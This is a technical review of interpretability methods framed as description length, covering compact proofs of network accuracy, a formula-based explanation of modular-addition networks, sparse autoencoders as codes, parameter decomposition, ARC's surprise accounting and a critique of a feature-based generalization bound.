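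Such a proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this type, the calculation's result is no higher than the network's accuracy. Running the calculation on one network's weights therefore gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record of the calculation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

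The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs. It takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations and gives the network's exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of how the network works.

The networks work in a simple way. The attention head copies the numbers it attends to, and it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of one. If the input is 5, 20, 22, 9, then 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as 20 and dominates the output.

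The researchers used this structure to write shorter proofs. Their cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. The network must be right on an input if it is right on every such sequence that uses only the input's numbers and has the same largest and last numbers. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases. The 100 sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers by assuming the worst about some of them, and they bring the total to 102 proof strategies.

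| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

A small change to a proof can make its guarantee much stronger. Minimizing f(x, y) and g(y, z) separately gives a valid lower bound on their sum without trying every combination of x, y and z, but the two minima may use different values of y, so the bound can be loose. If g depends mostly on y, we can first move its average over z into the other term, which leaves only a small remainder to minimize separately. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof takes about as many operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

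The last column of the table shows the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior completely, given the structure that the proof uses. For brute force, this is 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof relies mainly on three 64 × 64 tables, one of which lists how much attention each number gets for each possible last number. Even this proof leaves more values unexplained than the network has weights, so the measure is not the length of any code for the weights. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, although the last two rows are an exception.

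The short proofs guarantee much less than the true accuracy because a proof has to allow for small irregularities in the weights, which an explanation ignores. If 100 errors each have a size of 1 and random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they separately simplified each of the matrices that together determine the attention scores. Their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

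These proofs differ from the Occam bound, which relies on a sample of data and requires no understanding of the network. A compact proof needs no sample, but someone has to specify the task exactly and work out how the network performs it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks, and the better explanation gave a tighter limit with a shorter proof. Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

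### Replacing a table with a formula

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues applied the same standard to a well-studied type of network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that it represents numbers as angles, using cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k, and that its MLP, a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, doubles the angle k(a+b)/2 to get k(a+b). But they had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every possible input. Their explanation of the MLP was therefore a table of results, which is no shorter than a brute-force explanation.

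Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the neurons. Each one works mainly with a single frequency and has its own phase φ. It responds in proportion to max(0, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)), and its effect on the score for answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons is close to an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a+b−c)),

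with φ running from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in ordinary numerical integration.

Yip and colleagues' discovery shortened the explanation of the MLP without changing its weights, and the new explanation takes much less computation to check. The widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope of the curve limit the error of the approximation, so the weights are enough to bound what the MLP does, without running it on every input. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Yip and colleagues count a bound as nonvacuous if the error is below 100% of the correct value, which is a lenient standard, but their interpretation also held in another 150 networks.

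### The length of a message about activations

Few real tasks have an exact formula for the right answer. A measure that doesn't need one comes from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once, then the active features and their strengths for each token. If K features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

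K × (B + log2 D) bits.

For one public autoencoder for GPT-2, K is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

The number of active features, K, which people usually train autoencoders to minimize, is a poor target on its own because a wider dictionary can always reduce it. In the extreme case, the dictionary is a lookup table with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so K is 1, but an index into the table takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the message at 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. Their formula gives 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's message.

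The same problem appears on a smaller scale. Suppose a dictionary has two features, A and B, each active on 10% of tokens. It could instead have three: "only A", "only B" and "both". The split always reduces the average number of active features, but it doesn't always reduce the number of bits:

| Tokens with both A and B | Average active features, two / three | Bits per token, two / three |
|---|---|---|
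| 1% (A and B are unrelated) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 / 0.954 |
| 9% (A and B nearly always occur together) | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.938 / 0.598 |

Counting bits therefore favors a separate feature for "both" only when the combination is common enough to deserve one.

A short message isn't enough for understanding, however. A receiver who has GPT-2 can rebuild its activations exactly by running it on the text. Sending the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, a ninetieth of the length of the autoencoder's message, but it gives no insight into what the activations represent. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a second requirement, independent additivity: the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader might have to study how the features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. An autoencoder that only adds up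 its features meets the requirement, while one with a nonlinear decoder generally doesn't. Features can also form a tree, in which "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. This saves bits because the message can leave out "bird" whenever "animal" is inactive.

A test on images of handwritten digits compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Those with the fewest active features had learned whole digits, much like the training examples, while those with the most had learned small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had an intermediate number of active features, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

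The dictionary itself is long. For one layer of GPT-2, 25,000 features with 768 numbers each make 19 million numbers. Dictionaries of this size for all 12 layers would contain 230 million, nearly twice as many as the model's 124 million weights. But a dictionary shortens the message for each token. If each number in the dictionary takes 8 bits, the total saving equals the length of one dictionary after about 39,000 tokens.

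### Splitting the weights into parts

Activations are the results of a computation, so even a perfect description of them leaves out how the network produced them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead split the weights into components and tried to minimize the description of the components that the network uses on each input. Their training objective has three parts:

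- **Faithfulness:** all the components together must add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on each input, a few components must reproduce the network's output. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps only those, and trains them to match the original output.
- **Simplicity:** the weight matrices in each active component should have low rank, so that the component reads from and writes to few directions.

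They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network represented 40 input features in 10 dimensions. The method found a component for each feature, whereas standard matrix factorization could have found at most 10. The components' directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity 0.996), but their magnitudes were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. It also worked when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, but more components then mixed two functions. The results depended heavily on the training settings, and the method required too much computation for realistic networks.

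Later versions test more directly whether the network needs a component by removing it wholly or partly and checking the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers by letting a component's estimated importance depend on the surrounding tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

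Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a decomposition can pass a weak test without explaining anything. One could invent a component for each training example, with whatever weights produce the right output, and add one more so that all the components sum to the network's weights. This would again be a lookup table. To rule it out, they require that removing any combination of unimportant components leave the output unchanged, and they train against an adversary that searches for the most harmful combination. The invented components fail this test because they interfere with one another when several are present.

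Their objective has five terms. Two penalize changes in the output, under random and under adversarial removals. A third penalizes the number of important components on each input, and a fourth keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. The fifth discourages components that are important very often, because such a component may combine several unrelated mechanisms. Another reason for this term is description length. Rounding errors in a frequently used component damage more predictions, so its numbers need more bits.

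The method split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 usable components, each a matrix of rank one. On average, 205 components mattered at each position in a text. Many had a clear role, such as detecting "it" followed by a form of "to be". The full set is about as long as the weights, because 10,000 components of these shapes contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The description is short only for a particular input. Someone who already has the components needs about 1,400 bits to identify which ones matter at one position.

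This description is still approximate. Keeping just the important components raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could also still break the decomposition. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, but it rose to 40 after 320 steps, which is worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, since an adversary can always pick out tiny, harmless effects that happen to point in the same direction. Gross and colleagues' proofs have the same difficulty with worst-case errors.

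Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether they are minimizing the right length. An account of the computation has to cover both the weights in use and how the components interact in the network's nonlinear steps, so it can be long even when the list of weights is short. They regard their measure as a stand-in and know of no general way to measure how simple a component's computation is.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and use activations to narrow the choice. Each component switches on together with one feature of an autoencoder, and the active components must reproduce the matrix's output. They decomposed single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. To test how interpretable the components were, they gave a language model four texts that activated one component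 and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time (chance level) with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that unimportant ones be removable in any combination, so their components provide weaker evidence of how the original matrix works.

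### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported Gross and colleagues' work, believes that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes replacing them with heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation treats parts of a system as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, so its conclusions can change when someone finds more structure. For example, if one knows of no pattern in the digits of π, the natural estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros, though nobody has proved this. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits did, but the estimates come with no guarantee.

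ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences noted in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still is given those coincidences. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and 15 AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections. Its output is TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

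| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR saves more than half the bits. The explanation in the last row accounts for everything, because one of a statement and its negation must be true.

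Writing out the circuit would take 45 bits, one for each choice between AND and OR and one for each place where a NOT gate could go. The complete explanation takes 23 bits because it omits the 22 that specify which circuit fills the top half, which make no difference to why the output is always TRUE.

These numbers depend on an assumption about what a typical circuit looks like, just as any description length depends on the choice of code. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because ARC's calculation treats AND and OR as equally likely, and it would take more if OR gates were rare. If a network has memorized unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation.

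### Two kinds of description

Codes for weights and explanations differ in what they are for as well as in how long they are:

| Description | What one sends | What the receiver already has | Once or per input | What one may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned and quantized weights | Positions and values of the remaining weights | Architecture and decoding program | Once | Precision that hardly affects the output |
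| Requential code | Numbers of the selected training batches | Untrained network, seed and training program | Once | Differences between student and teacher |
| Compact proof | A calculation that limits the error | The weights and a definition of the task | Once, for all inputs | Details, if the proof allows for their worst effect |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary, active features and their strengths | An understanding of what each feature means | Dictionary once, features for every token | Activations that the dictionary doesn't capture |
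| Parameter decomposition | Components and a list of the important ones | Architecture | Components once, list for every position | Components that don't affect the output |
| Surprise accounting | Patterns in the network | The network and an assumption about typical networks | Once per behavior | Anything that one can treat as random |

The descriptions in the first two rows produce a working network for a computer to run. In the other rows, the receiver often already has the network and wants to know why it behaves as it does. The units also differ. Unlike the length of a compressed file, a proof's length is a number of operations, so it measures computing time, as logical depth does.

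A network whose weights take many bits to store can therefore have a short explanation. Stored at 32 bits each, the weights of one of Gross and colleagues' networks take 266,000 bits, and they differ from one random start to the next. Yet one sentence explains all 151 networks: they attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. An exact code for the weights would also have to encode the noise that this sentence leaves out.

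A network's weights can also have a short description when no short explanation of its behavior is known. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Lotfi and colleagues trained in a random subspace can be described in fewer than 10,000 bits, but no one has a comparably short explanation of how it tells a cat from a dog.

Some kinds of compression may shorten both the description of the weights and the explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which compressing a model's structure guarantees a more concise explanation. The method rearranges the network into simpler parts without changing its function, whereas a method such as Huffman coding shortens the file but leaves the parts unchanged.

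### Can the length of an explanation bound the error?

If short codes for weights lead to guarantees on new data, short explanations might too. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, tried to build such a guarantee from autoencoder features. They collect the features that are active at least once on a calibration text. If this pool contains P of the dictionary's m features, their complexity measure is

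SSD = P × ln(e × m/P),

where e is about 2.718. SSD takes the place of the description length in the Occam bound, and further terms cover the autoencoder's errors and any features outside the pool. With 70,000 test sequences, the limit on the loss was 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing.

The proof treats the language model and the autoencoder as fixed before anyone draws the test sequences, which makes a complexity term unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to GPT-2's loss on the same sequences, adds a margin of only about 0.08 bits and gives a limit below 8 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this simpler bound is tighter, but they prefer their own because it relates generalization to the structure of the model's features.

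That link is weak, because the complexity term accounts only for the choice of pool. The pool is chosen on separate calibration text, so it is also fixed in advance and its choice doesn't need to be accounted for. The formula also greatly overstates the number of possible pools. GPT-2's pool contains 24,399 of 24,576 features, so it can be specified by naming the 177 missing ones, which takes about 1,050 nats, whereas SSD is about 24,600. Using the exact count would reduce the complexity penalty from 7.0 to 1.4 bits per token. If the pool contained the whole dictionary, there would be no choice to account for, but SSD would be at its maximum.

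Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also conclude that larger models have more compressible features, because Gemma's bound beats random guessing with fewer test sequences than GPT-2's. But Gemma's autoencoder has a third fewer features, which lowers SSD, and its larger vocabulary makes random guessing easier to beat. Gemma's features also needed less calibration text to cover new inputs, though having fewer features may partly explain this. The bound is valid if the test text is independent of the data used to train both networks, but it doesn't show that interpretable features are the reason the models generalize.
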